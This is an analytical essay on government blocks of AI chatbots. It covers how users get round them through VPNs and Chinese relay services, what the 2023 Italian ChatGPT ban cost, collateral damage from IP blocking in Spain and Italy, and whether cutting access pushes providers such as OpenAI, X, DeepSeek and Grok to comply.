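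People who post on YouTube behaved differently from people who watch. Brand Analytics, which counts authors and posts, found that Russian-language authors fell by 34% in 2024 and content by 22%. In 2025 authors rose by 7% and content by nearly 20%. That left authors at about 71% of their original number and content at about 94% of its original volume, so the average author was posting roughly a third more. Some authors live outside Russia, where the slowdown does not reach them, but the pattern is what one would expect if the heaviest contributors are the least willing to leave.

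In late 2025 the Russian authorities degraded WhatsApp to push people towards MAX, a state-backed messenger, but some users may have moved to Telegram instead. WhatsApp's daily audience fell by 10.2 million between November and December, while Telegram's rose by 6.2 million. Official figures show MAX growing quickly too, but Re: Russia considers them inflated.

### Where blocked users go

The most careful work on what people use instead of a blocked site concerns pirate film and music sites in Britain, where courts order internet providers to block them. Danaher, Smith and Telang, economists at Carnegie Mellon and Wellesley, and their co-authors tracked a panel of consumers' web browsing before and after three rounds of blocking. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, because any change caused by the blocks should be largest among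 heavy users.

The first round, in 2012, covered a single site, The Pirate Bay. It reduced total piracy only slightly and did not increase the use of paid services, because users went to other pirate sites, copies of The Pirate Bay, or VPNs. In 2013 the courts blocked 19 major sites, and their former users visited paid streaming services about 12% more. The most successful round came in 2014, when the courts blocked another 53 sites. Visits to those sites fell by about 90%, but total piracy among affected users fell by only 22%, because much of their piracy had taken place on sites the order did not cover.

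The researchers' centre received money from the American film industry, which favours blocking. Independent replication would therefore be useful, although the same researchers also published the finding that blocking The Pirate Bay alone achieved little.

AI image tools look more like pirate sites than social networks. A social network is hard to replace because the user's friends are on it, but someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate does not care which tool makes it. There are many such tools, and people can run open-weight image models on their own computers. A government that blocks only Grok is therefore closer to Britain in 2012, when it blocked The Pirate Bay, than to Britain in 2014, when it blocked 53 piracy sites.

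American age-check laws provide similar evidence. From 2023 onwards, many states required pornography sites to verify that visitors were adults. Some sites complied, some refused to serve people in those states, and others ignored the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare each state with a weighted mix of states that had no such law. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that had complied were down by 51%, searches for the largest site that had not were up by 48%, and searches for VPNs were up by about 24%. The study cannot measure how many people got round the checks, because search data does not record visits and people who already have a VPN do not need to search for one. But it does show many people choosing a different site, which takes less effort than installing a VPN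 and leaves them with a provider less willing to obey the law.

Britain introduced age checks for pornography on 25 July 2025, and VPN companies quickly reported large increases in demand. Proton said its hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%, but it did not give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 10 sign-ups an hour to 150 or from 10,000 to 150,000. The companies also benefit from the publicity. Ofcom, the communications regulator, later estimated independently that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the checks to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November.

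The rise was real, then, but about two-thirds of it disappeared within a few months. Ofcom also found that visits to pornography sites in general had fallen by almost a third. Some of that fall must come from people whose visits no longer counted as British because they were using a VPN. A rise of 250,000 daily VPN users is small beside the roughly 14 million British adults who visited pornography sites in a month, although daily and monthly numbers are not directly comparable. (VPN and Tor use also rose in Italy in 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable there.)

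These age checks resemble geoblocking more than a network block, since the website decides whom to admit. YouTube's removal of Russian state media was also carried out by the service rather than the network. Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) found that the removal almost eliminated comments on the banned channels' videos, but comments on other videos suddenly increased. Measuring engagement only on the banned channels would have made the policy look more effective than it was.

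People may also stop using a blocked service without much protest. Nepal banned TikTok in November 2023 and lifted the ban in August 2024. For *Regulating Social Media* (2025), Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues surveyed 108 TikTok users there in the month the ban ended. Many had moved to other platforms, a dedicated group had kept using TikTok, and respondents were often sceptical of the ban but accepted it passively. The survey was small and conducted online, so it can illustrate the range of reactions but not how common each one was.

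### The trade in Claude and ChatGPT

The largest body of evidence on how users get round blocks on AI services comes from China, where the state blocks ChatGPT while OpenAI and Anthropic themselves refuse to serve users. News reports often describe both barriers as a Chinese block.

Besides a VPN, a Chinese user needs a foreign phone number, a foreign bank card and an account that the company doesn't close. Services known in English as relays and in Chinese as "transfer stations" have grown up to sell ready-made access. 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly) describes how they work in its investigation *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). An operator registers or buys accounts for foreign models in bulk and pools them. A server outside China passes each customer's question to the provider through one of the accounts and sends back the answer. Customers pay the operator by ordinary Chinese means and use a single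 connection point. Free software handles most of this, so an operator can start with 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (a few hundred dollars).

It is uncertain how many people use relays, and the most quotable numbers have the weakest sourcing. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) says that tens of thousands of resellers reportedly exist, but it cites a Korean newspaper that was partly summarising another outlet. The widely repeated count of six resellers among about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building comes from one occupant, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

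Researchers at the American security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and the total later grew to more than 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first batch was spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. In one cluster of 304 relays, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because many relays may be idle, an address can stand for one person or a whole office, and the researchers picked the cluster for closer study. But even several million users would be a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of people in China who use domestic AI services.

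Relay traffic is an imperfect measure of circumvention. Relays often sell access far below the official price, sometimes at a tenth of it or less, by exploiting free trials or using stolen payment cards. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that buyers want cheap access as well as a way past location limits. Some would presumably use a relay even if Anthropic opened its service to China.

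Some customers of relay services don't get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 relays that scientists had used in 187 academic papers. It tested three of them against the official versions and found widespread differences in behaviour and signs that some connections were passing off one model as another. Someone who thinks they have got round the restriction on Claude may be using a cheaper Chinese model. China News Weekly reports that Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student in California, and her research group tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into the answers.

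Companies with the most to gain have found more elaborate routes. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, reached Claude through foreign entities and cloud services. Resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to IANS. Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is right, a handful of companies caused much of the harm that Anthropic most wanted to prevent, and its location checks did not stop them.

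#### The police action of 2026

Chinese authorities then moved against the relay operators. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his service. He said police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and that he was on bail and expected a conviction. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned the public that relays risked leaks of personal data, illegal data trading and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. A Shanghai defence lawyer, Shao Shiwei, told China News Weekly that evading a foreign platform's account checks could count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese law. If so, Chinese police could end up enforcing access limits set by American companies.

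The action seems to have shut down much of the visible trade. *AI中转站的生死一梦*, published in August by the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), cites a rough estimate from people in the business that 60 to 70% of the relays that could be found online disappeared within three months. Some operators closed as soon as they heard of a colleague's arrest, and others began applying for licences.

It is hard to know how much of this the police caused. Many small relays last only one to three months before their owners vanish with customers' money and reopen under another name. A security team that went back to a group of relay sites after half a year found that more than 70% of the addresses no longer worked. Providers also close accounts in bulk, which shuts relays down without any police involvement. Team Cymru's count of more than 80,000 servers dates from September, after the arrests, so the trade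 had not collapsed. That count does not contradict the trade insiders' estimate, which was of advertised websites rather than servers.

The police went after sellers and left buyers alone. That approach does not require inspecting everyone's traffic, and any country with laws against fraud and stolen cards could follow it. It works less well when the seller operates abroad.

### What a leaky block does to use and to harm

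Circumvention matters most when a few users cause most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in a country, and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, cause 80% of the harm, for instance by producing large numbers of abusive images. The other 990,000 cause the remaining 20%, mostly through occasional misuse. If the government orders a network block, suppose 15% of ordinary users get round it, compared with 80% of the heavy abusers, because they want the service more.

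The service then still has 148,500 ordinary users (15% of 990,000) and 8,000 heavy abusers (80% of 10,000). The total, 156,500, is about 84% lower than before the block.

If the users who remain behave as before, the heavy abusers still cause 80% of their original 80% share of the harm, which is 64% of the total. Ordinary users still cause 15% of their original 20% share, which is 3%. Together they cause 67% of the original harm, a fall of only 33%.

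The result depends heavily on the share of heavy abusers who get round the block. The table shows the result for different values of that share, with everything else held constant.

| Heavy abusers who get round the block | Fall in use | Fall in harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% (the same as everyone else) | 85% | 85% |
| 40% | 85% | 65% |
| 80% | 84% | 33% |
| 95% | 84% | 21% |

A regulator watching only the number of users would see almost the same success in all four rows. Golovchenko's finding that pro-Russian users were as affected as others gives some support to the first row, while the recovery of YouTube posts in Russia and the conduct of the Chinese AI firms give some support to lower rows. No study has measured how many people who make sexual deepfakes get round a block.

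Substitution reduces the benefit further. If half of the harm driven off the blocked service reappears on another, a 33% fall becomes a fall of about 17%. But heavy abusers who stay may do less harm, because a VPN slows them down or the service closes accounts it catches. The example leaves this out, so it may understate the block's effect.

### Aims a leaky block can still serve

A block that most people respect can protect those people from the service. If the concern is that a chatbot collects personal data unlawfully, as it was with DeepSeek in Italy, harm falls roughly in line with use. People who keep using it through a relay are worse off than before, since the relay's operator can also read and keep what they type. Those who use a VPN may lose protections that the provider applies only in their own country, because they appear to be elsewhere.

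A block can also prevent harms that happen by accident or on impulse, such as a child stumbling on a chatbot that offers sexual conversations or a teenager making a humiliating picture. A determined teenager will find another way, and the American search data suggest it may be a site with weaker rules.

A short block can also limit harm while a provider fixes its service. VPN use in Britain took about three weeks to peak after age checks began, but in China the rush to VPNs came within a day of Instagram's block. So the period before people adapt may be brief, but a few days might be enough if the provider is already fixing a newly released feature that is producing thousands of abusive images.

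Leaky blocks are poorly suited to stopping a small number of skilled or well-funded users, including foreign companies copying a model, organised producers of abusive images, and anyone able to run an open-weight model at home. A block that stopped them would require the traffic inspection that Russia installed after it failed to block Telegram, or a ban on VPNs, which some politicians have proposed. If users can also switch to many similar services, as with image tools, the British piracy results suggest that a government would have to block dozens of services to reduce the harm, and keep blocking new ones as they appear.

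## What a block costs

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy on 31 March 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it on 28 April. The withdrawal came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours to see what people lose when an AI service disappears. They have studied the effects on programmers, share prices and financial analysts, and *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) examines how many reviews shoppers write. Because OpenAI geoblocked its own service, these studies don't measure the damage to other websites that a network block can cause.

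### Programmers in Italy

Many people cite a 50% fall in programmers' output from the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that figure in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which they finished while the ban was still in force. They compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in activity in Austria and France from the change in Italy over the same days.

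The 50% refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to download. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release. In the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points more in Italy than in the other two countries. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so one would expect about 46 cases of someone publishing a release over two days. The estimated effect is about 23 fewer.

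Broader measures of output, such as the amount of code users submitted, showed no statistically significant change. Users without a listed organisation showed none on any measure, and the effect on releases was gone over the next three working days. The paper's main results contain 16 estimates of the ban's effect, and only the one for releases passes the usual 5% test. If the ban had no effect, about one in 20 such estimates would still pass by chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky had a reason for making releases their preferred measure, since a release needs working code, but the abstract describes the result simply as a fall in output.

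In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their 2023 paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after. Output did not change significantly, either overall or among experienced developers (those with accounts opened before 2017). But users closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Among people working on the same projects, experienced Italians' output was about a fifth lower, so the ban may have made this group less productive.

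Surprisingly, less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about 8%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The rise in accepted changes holds up after correcting for testing many outcomes, but the evidence for the rise in activity becomes much weaker. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 gave beginners faulty code they could not recognise as faulty. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions wrongly and people missed the mistakes 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

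A longer study found the opposite for beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. The combined number of new projects, code submissions and proposed changes fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

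| Study | Comparison | Days of the ban covered | Measure | Result in Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | First two working days | Chance of publishing a release | Down about 50%, only for users with a listed organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | Chance of any productive activity | No significant change overall, up about 8% for less experienced users |
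| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Number of contributions | Down 6.4% overall, down 15.2% for the newest users |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show how people work. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found a fall of 8.7% in the first week alone. The two teams also defined beginners differently, and they measured different things: one recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, and the other counted how much they did. A beginner who worked on more days but submitted less code would fit both results.

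The 6.4% fall may partly reflect holidays. It was concentrated in the first and last weeks of the ban and was close to zero in the third. The first week led into Easter, and the last contained Italy's Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for public holidays, but not for people who took extra days off around them. France, which supplied most of the comparison group, has no holiday on Liberation Day. Bonabi and colleagues also report that developers shared more knowledge after ChatGPT returned, such as by reviewing each other's code, and count the 9.6% rise as a benefit of access. But the rise is measured against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so something besides access must have contributed.

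All of these studies rely on GitHub's public projects, so none covers work that companies keep private. My best reading is a loss of a few percent for programmers in general, with the effect on beginners unresolved.

### Getting round the Italian ban

How much a ban costs depends partly on how quickly people find a way around it. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries and found that searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban. The points are on Google's scale, which sets the busiest day in the period at 100. The increase averaged about 21 points over the working week and faded day by day. Because the scale is relative, it does not show how many people searched or how many went on to use a VPN.

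Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Ordinary use barely changed, but the number of Italians entering through "bridges", which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people chose bridges to avoid being refused by ChatGPT. However, a bridge hides Tor from the user's internet provider, and Italian providers were not blocking ChatGPT. OpenAI saw only the address where traffic left Tor, which was the same kind of address with or without a bridge. Users may have misunderstood this, or the rise may have had another cause.

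The 2023 paper attributes the missing releases to time that developers spent looking for a way around the ban. The data fit that explanation but do not test it, because the search and Tor figures cover the whole country, not just developers. Employees may also have had fewer options than people at home, since many companies forbid VPNs on their networks.

Rival chatbots offered less help than they would today. The 2024 paper lists Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives that Italians could still use, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard launched in the EU only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, remained available, as did GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, which suggests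 that few people switched to Copilot.

### Investors and analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines the ban's effect on share prices. It sorts Italian companies by how much of their staff's work ChatGPT could do or assist, and compares them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse during the ban, and smaller and newer companies suffered most.

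The 9% loss is too large to come only from the work companies lost during four weeks without ChatGPT. A share price reflects many years of expected profit. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, one month's profit makes up about 0.6% of the price, and 9% equals about 16 months' profit. A temporary loss would be expected to reverse once ChatGPT came back, but the shares of exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the next two months. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had become unsure about future regulation. They also found no significant change in the value of the Italian market as a whole, possibly because large companies gained a little when smaller rivals lost a useful tool.

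The journal version, published two years later as *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. Its main comparison is more convincing because it is between analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same company. Those in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares also widened, which usually means that some traders know more than others.

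### Why the same ban would cost more now

When Italians lost access to ChatGPT, it was four months old, and GPT-4, the first version that many professionals found dependable, had been out for about two weeks. People mostly used it by typing into a web page and copying the answer, so losing it was only an inconvenience for companies. Many companies have since connected models directly to their customer service, document searches and accounting, and programmers hand whole tasks to AI agents that work for hours. Blocking these services would stop work that companies may no longer have anyone ready to do by hand.

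The 2023 evidence most favourable to a ban, that beginners did better without ChatGPT, may also be the most outdated. If they did better because ChatGPT misled them, the benefit would be much smaller with today's models, which make far fewer programming mistakes.

The wider choice of rival chatbots makes a block less disruptive. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another in minutes. To switch, a company that has built its software around one provider has to rewrite instructions, test the results and perhaps sign a new contract. A regulator can spare such companies this work by leaving the developer interface's domain name out of a DNS block, but other people's apps could then still use the blocked service.

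Italy may not be typical either. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) describes a country with many small companies where new technology spreads slowly. A country whose companies adopted AI faster would have more to lose. Researchers can't estimate current costs by comparing countries during the 18 days in June 2026 when two Anthropic models were offline, because Anthropic switched them off worldwide.

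### Websites nobody meant to block

Network blocks can also cut off lawful sites, a problem a US court considered in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004). A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the state order internet providers to disable access to child sexual abuse images, and the attorney general's office sent providers hundreds of notices. The providers mostly blocked IP addresses or whole domain names because they had no practical way to block single pages. To block fewer than 400 illegal sites, they cut off more than 1.19 million lawful ones.

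The judge struck the law down because it suppressed a great deal of speech protected by the First Amendment and affected people outside Pennsylvania. The providers' networks crossed state lines, so customers elsewhere lost the same sites. The state had a very strong reason for blocking, but the judge found little evidence that the law had reduced the abuse of children. Anyone who wanted the images could still reach them through an intermediary server, and the owners of the lawful sites often did not know that a block was keeping visitors out.

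#### Football in Spain

Spain is now blocking IP addresses on a larger scale. In December 2024 a Barcelona court let LaLiga, the top football league, and the broadcasting arm of the telecoms company Telefónica require internet providers to block IP addresses used for pirate streams during matches. LaLiga's president has said that providers block about 3,000 addresses each weekend. Many of them belong to the hosting company Cloudflare, which serves many sites from each address.

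OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* provides the most detailed measurement, covering January to June 2026. It used volunteers' tests to find addresses that stopped responding in Spain but still worked from Germany, then checked which of 9.2 million domain names pointed to them. About 554,500 names, or 6%, were affected at some point, and 90% of these were on Cloudflare. In a typical match, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 names. A single address belonging to Squarespace, which hosts websites for small businesses, accounted for 18,592 names. The blocks also affected several Amnesty International sites and the websites of the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo.

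These numbers are uncertain. A name counted as affected if the block hit it on any one network at any time, and many of the names probably get few visitors from Spain. Most providers also lifted the blocks soon after the matches ended. OONI began its daily check of names only in May, so it matched earlier blocks to May's records. Cloudflare paid for part of the research, and LaLiga disputes the method, as Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. But OONI may also have missed some blocks, because it could not test every address and counted an address as blocked only if more than 90% of tests failed.

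More worryingly, one provider, Digi, answered in the website's place with a false security certificate instead of dropping connections. OONI found this at 7,334 of the 7,441 addresses it identified, although those 7,334 hosted only about 2% of the affected names. When a browser receives a false certificate, it normally warns that someone may be trying to steal the visitor's information. People who see that warning every weekend on harmless sites may learn to click past it.

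By October 2026, LaLiga's anti-piracy blocks had cut off Olivier Maras, a consultant in the province of Alicante, from his own business for 115 hours, according to *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026). On a Saturday night in November, the blocks took down the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet provider, where customers report faults such as websites that will not load. By Sunday the forum had moved from Cloudflare to Amazon (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*).

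Despite the damage, the blocks returned with the new season (Camiña, 2026, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*). In November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear a challenge by RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, because it found that the case lacked special constitutional significance. The court did not rule on whether the blocks were lawful. LaLiga has also obtained orders requiring two VPN companies to block 16 pirate sites for users in Spain.

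LaLiga cannot stop every pirate app by blocking domain names, because some apps connect straight to an IP address. Some hosting companies also ignore complaints. OONI cites a paper from the EU's intellectual property office that accepts IP blocking in such cases but recommends excluding addresses that many websites share. Cloudflare, which has an obvious interest, argues that sharing is unavoidable because there are far more domain names than addresses.

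#### Piracy Shield in Italy

Italy automated the same idea with Piracy Shield, a platform its communications regulator, AGCOM, has run since February 2024. Rights holders enter the IP addresses and domain names of pirate streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. By January 2026 AGCOM had counted more than 65,000 blocked domain names and about 14,000 blocked IP addresses.

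Within weeks of the launch, the platform blocked a Cloudflare address and took many unrelated websites offline. In October 2024 it blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and Italians could not retrieve their files for several hours. TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* notes criticism of both the Italian and Spanish systems. Blocking by domain name does not prevent such outages if someone enters the wrong name, and people who have 30 minutes to act and face a penalty for being late are unlikely to check.

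A block on an AI service would avoid some of this. A regulator would name one company and a few domain names, and have days to check the list. If providers blocked only those names, they would probably take down very little else. Blocking IP addresses would be riskier because ChatGPT's website, among others, sits behind Cloudflare.

### Shutdown cost calculators

Campaigners and journalists often estimate the cost of internet shutdowns with one of two free online calculators, but these may not suit a block on a chatbot.

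NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions, runs the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST). The user picks a country, a number of days, and whether the government has cut the whole internet or certain social networks. The tool builds on a method that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in 2016. At its simplest, the method multiplies a country's annual output by the share that depends on the internet and by the fraction of the year the cut lasts. If a country produces $2 trillion a year and 6% of that depends on the internet, its internet economy is worth $120 billion a year, or about $329 million a day. A 28-day cut would then cost about $9.2 billion.

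The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, launched its NetLoss calculator in 2023. NetLoss applies a statistical model to past shutdowns to estimate how output, employment and foreign investment differed from what they would otherwise have been, after allowing for other events that often happen at the same time, such as protests and armed conflict. This is better than multiplying shares, because a shop that loses its connection for a day may sell the same goods a day later, and COST would count that sale as lost.

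Neither method works for a single AI service. Adapting COST would require knowing what share of a country's output depends on that service, which no statistical office measures. Even a good estimate of that share would overstate the loss, because a lawyer without a chatbot still writes the contract, only more slowly. NetLoss is based on events that cut off payments, orders and messages at once, whereas blocking a chatbot leaves all of these running, along with competing chatbots. Both calculators also assume that people stay cut off, but many Italians started looking for a way round the ban on the first working day.

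A more useful estimate starts from the time people save. Suppose a million workers use one chatbot, it saves each of them two hours a week, and an hour of their time is worth €30. If nobody finds an alternative, a block costs €60 million a week. Now suppose 70% of them switch to a rival or get round the block, and each spends three hours doing so. That is a one-time cost of €63 million, while the other 30% lose €18 million a week.

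| Length of the block | Nobody switches | 70% switch or get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | €60 million | €81 million |
| Four weeks | €240 million | €135 million |

In a short block, finding an alternative is more trouble than going without. Workers who knew that the service would return in a week would do better to wait, but Italians in 2023 did not know when it would return. A block is harder on a company that has built its systems on the service. If switching took 20 hours per worker, the company would not recoup that time within four weeks, so it would either bear the full loss or pay for a move that it might not have needed.

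## Whether cutting access changes an uncooperative provider

A block also costs the provider money, and a government may impose one for that reason. Malaysia's regulator, for example, promised to restore Grok once effective safeguards were in place. If the company complies within weeks, users lose the service briefly and may get a safer one back. If it refuses, the government must keep the block indefinitely or lift it without getting the changes it wanted.

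### What the provider stands to lose

A company that cares only about money can compare the loss it expects from the block with the cost of doing what the government wants. It gives way if

V × T × (1 − L) > C

Here V is what the market is worth to the company each month, T is the number of months it expects the block to last, L is leakage (the share of that value it keeps because users get around the block), and C is the cost of complying.

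Suppose a market is worth $2 million a month, the company expects a 12-month block, and leakage is 25%. Refusing to comply would cost the company 2 × 12 × 0.75, or $18 million. If complying costs $10 million, the company complies. In a market worth $0.5 million a month, the loss is only $4.5 million, so the same company refuses. With the same block length, leakage and compliance cost, a block works only if the market is worth more than about $1.1 million a month.

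How long the company expects a block to last matters as much as market size. If the company in the $2 million market thinks that angry users or a court will end the block after three months, its expected loss falls to $4.5 million, the same as in the small market. Governments can also increase the loss by acting together. If four other countries of the same size copied the small market's block, the company would face a loss of $22.5 million and would do better to comply.

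Once a company has built a filter for one country, switching it on in another costs very little. But the company may still refuse because it fears that giving way to one government will bring demands from many others.

Fines, frozen bank accounts and threats to local staff also hurt a provider, even without a block. Several governments used them while cutting access, which makes it hard to tell how much the cut achieved.

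| Case | What the authorities wanted | What the provider did | How long the cut lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | Privacy notices, ways to object to the use of data, an age check | Met the conditions for reopening | 28 days |
| X in Brazil, 2024 (a social network) | Suspension of accounts, a legal representative, payment of fines | Did all three | 39 days |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | An end to the processing of Italians' data | Withdrew its app, kept its website open | No settlement by March 2026 |
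| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Lawful transfers of data abroad, deletion of some prompts, a Korean privacy policy | Accepted some of the demands | 72 days, for new downloads only |
| Grok in the Philippines, 2026 | Protection against sexual deepfakes | Promised to remove image manipulation | 5 days |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Effective safeguards | Said it had put them in place | 12 days |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Safeguards and compliance with local law | Gave written commitments | 22 days |

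### OpenAI had little reason to refuse

On 3 April 2023, the first working day after ChatGPT went offline in Italy, OpenAI emailed the Italian regulator, Garante Privacy, to offer a meeting. Its managers spoke to the regulator by video two days later. On 11 April the regulator set out nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and promised to suspend its order if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

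The seven conditions were easy for OpenAI to meet, and none required it to retrain a model. It had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to Italian users when they signed up or returned. It had to give people ways to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected, or their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. It had to ask Italian users their age and turn away anyone who said they were a minor. It could keep using Italians' conversations for training if it relied on their consent or on its "legitimate interest" under EU law rather than its contract with them. OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

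Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with these changes and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. The timing supports this, but OpenAI was hardly uncooperative. It had cut off Italian users itself and immediately offered to cooperate. It also had more at stake than the Italian market, because regulators in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations that spring. Since complying cost little and OpenAI risked losing the whole European market, almost any version of the formula predicts that it would give way.

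After the service returned, OpenAI still had two conditions to meet. It had to produce a plan for proper age verification and, by 15 May 2023, run a public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the same media, which suggests that whatever OpenAI had done by then had not satisfied the regulator.

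OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the law. Italy therefore gained no money or precedent from the fine, whereas cutting access had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month.

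### X gave way in Brazil

The best evidence that a network block can make a provider comply after it openly defies the authorities comes from a social network. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office rather than obey orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, to suspend certain accounts. Moraes accused the account holders of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Brazilian law requires a foreign company like X to have a legal representative in the country. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X until it named one, suspended the accounts and paid its fines. X's owner, Elon Musk, called Moraes a dictator.

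On 18 September X began working again for many Brazilians because the company had moved its traffic to Cloudflare's network. X called this an accident. Moraes treated it as evasion and set a fine of 5 million reais (about $900,000) for each day it continued. Within days X's lawyers told the court the company would comply. It named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais, and Moraes restored access on 8 October.

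The court also pressured X by taking about 18 million reais from its bank accounts and those of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover unpaid fines. But this was a small sum for Musk's businesses, and X had been running up fines before the block without changing course. Losing about 20 million users probably mattered more, especially as rivals such as Bluesky were gaining millions of them. Users who move to a rival may stay there after the block ends, so a provider's loss can exceed the profit it misses during the block.

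During the same weeks, X gave in to a regulator in Ireland without being blocked. In August 2024, the Irish data protection regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Irish courts can enforce orders against it directly. Cutting access should add the most pressure on providers with no office or money within a court's reach, but those providers often have little business in the country to lose.

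### DeepSeek treated two countries differently

DeepSeek had little or no revenue to lose in Italy. Its website had been open to Italians since November 2023, and it released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. AGCM (2025), the Italian competition authority, records that the company had no offices outside China, offered its chatbot for free and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. Italian users may still have been useful as a source of data.

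The privacy regulator's order of 30 January threatened fines and criminal penalties, which would be hard to enforce against a company based entirely in China, and the website stayed open. The regulator then wrote to Aiip, an association of internet providers, to point out the offence. It had no legal power to require a network block, as Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Aiip's members did not block the site, and Italy's largest internet providers did not belong to Aiip. The regulator told Longo that without a way to block unlawful services "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

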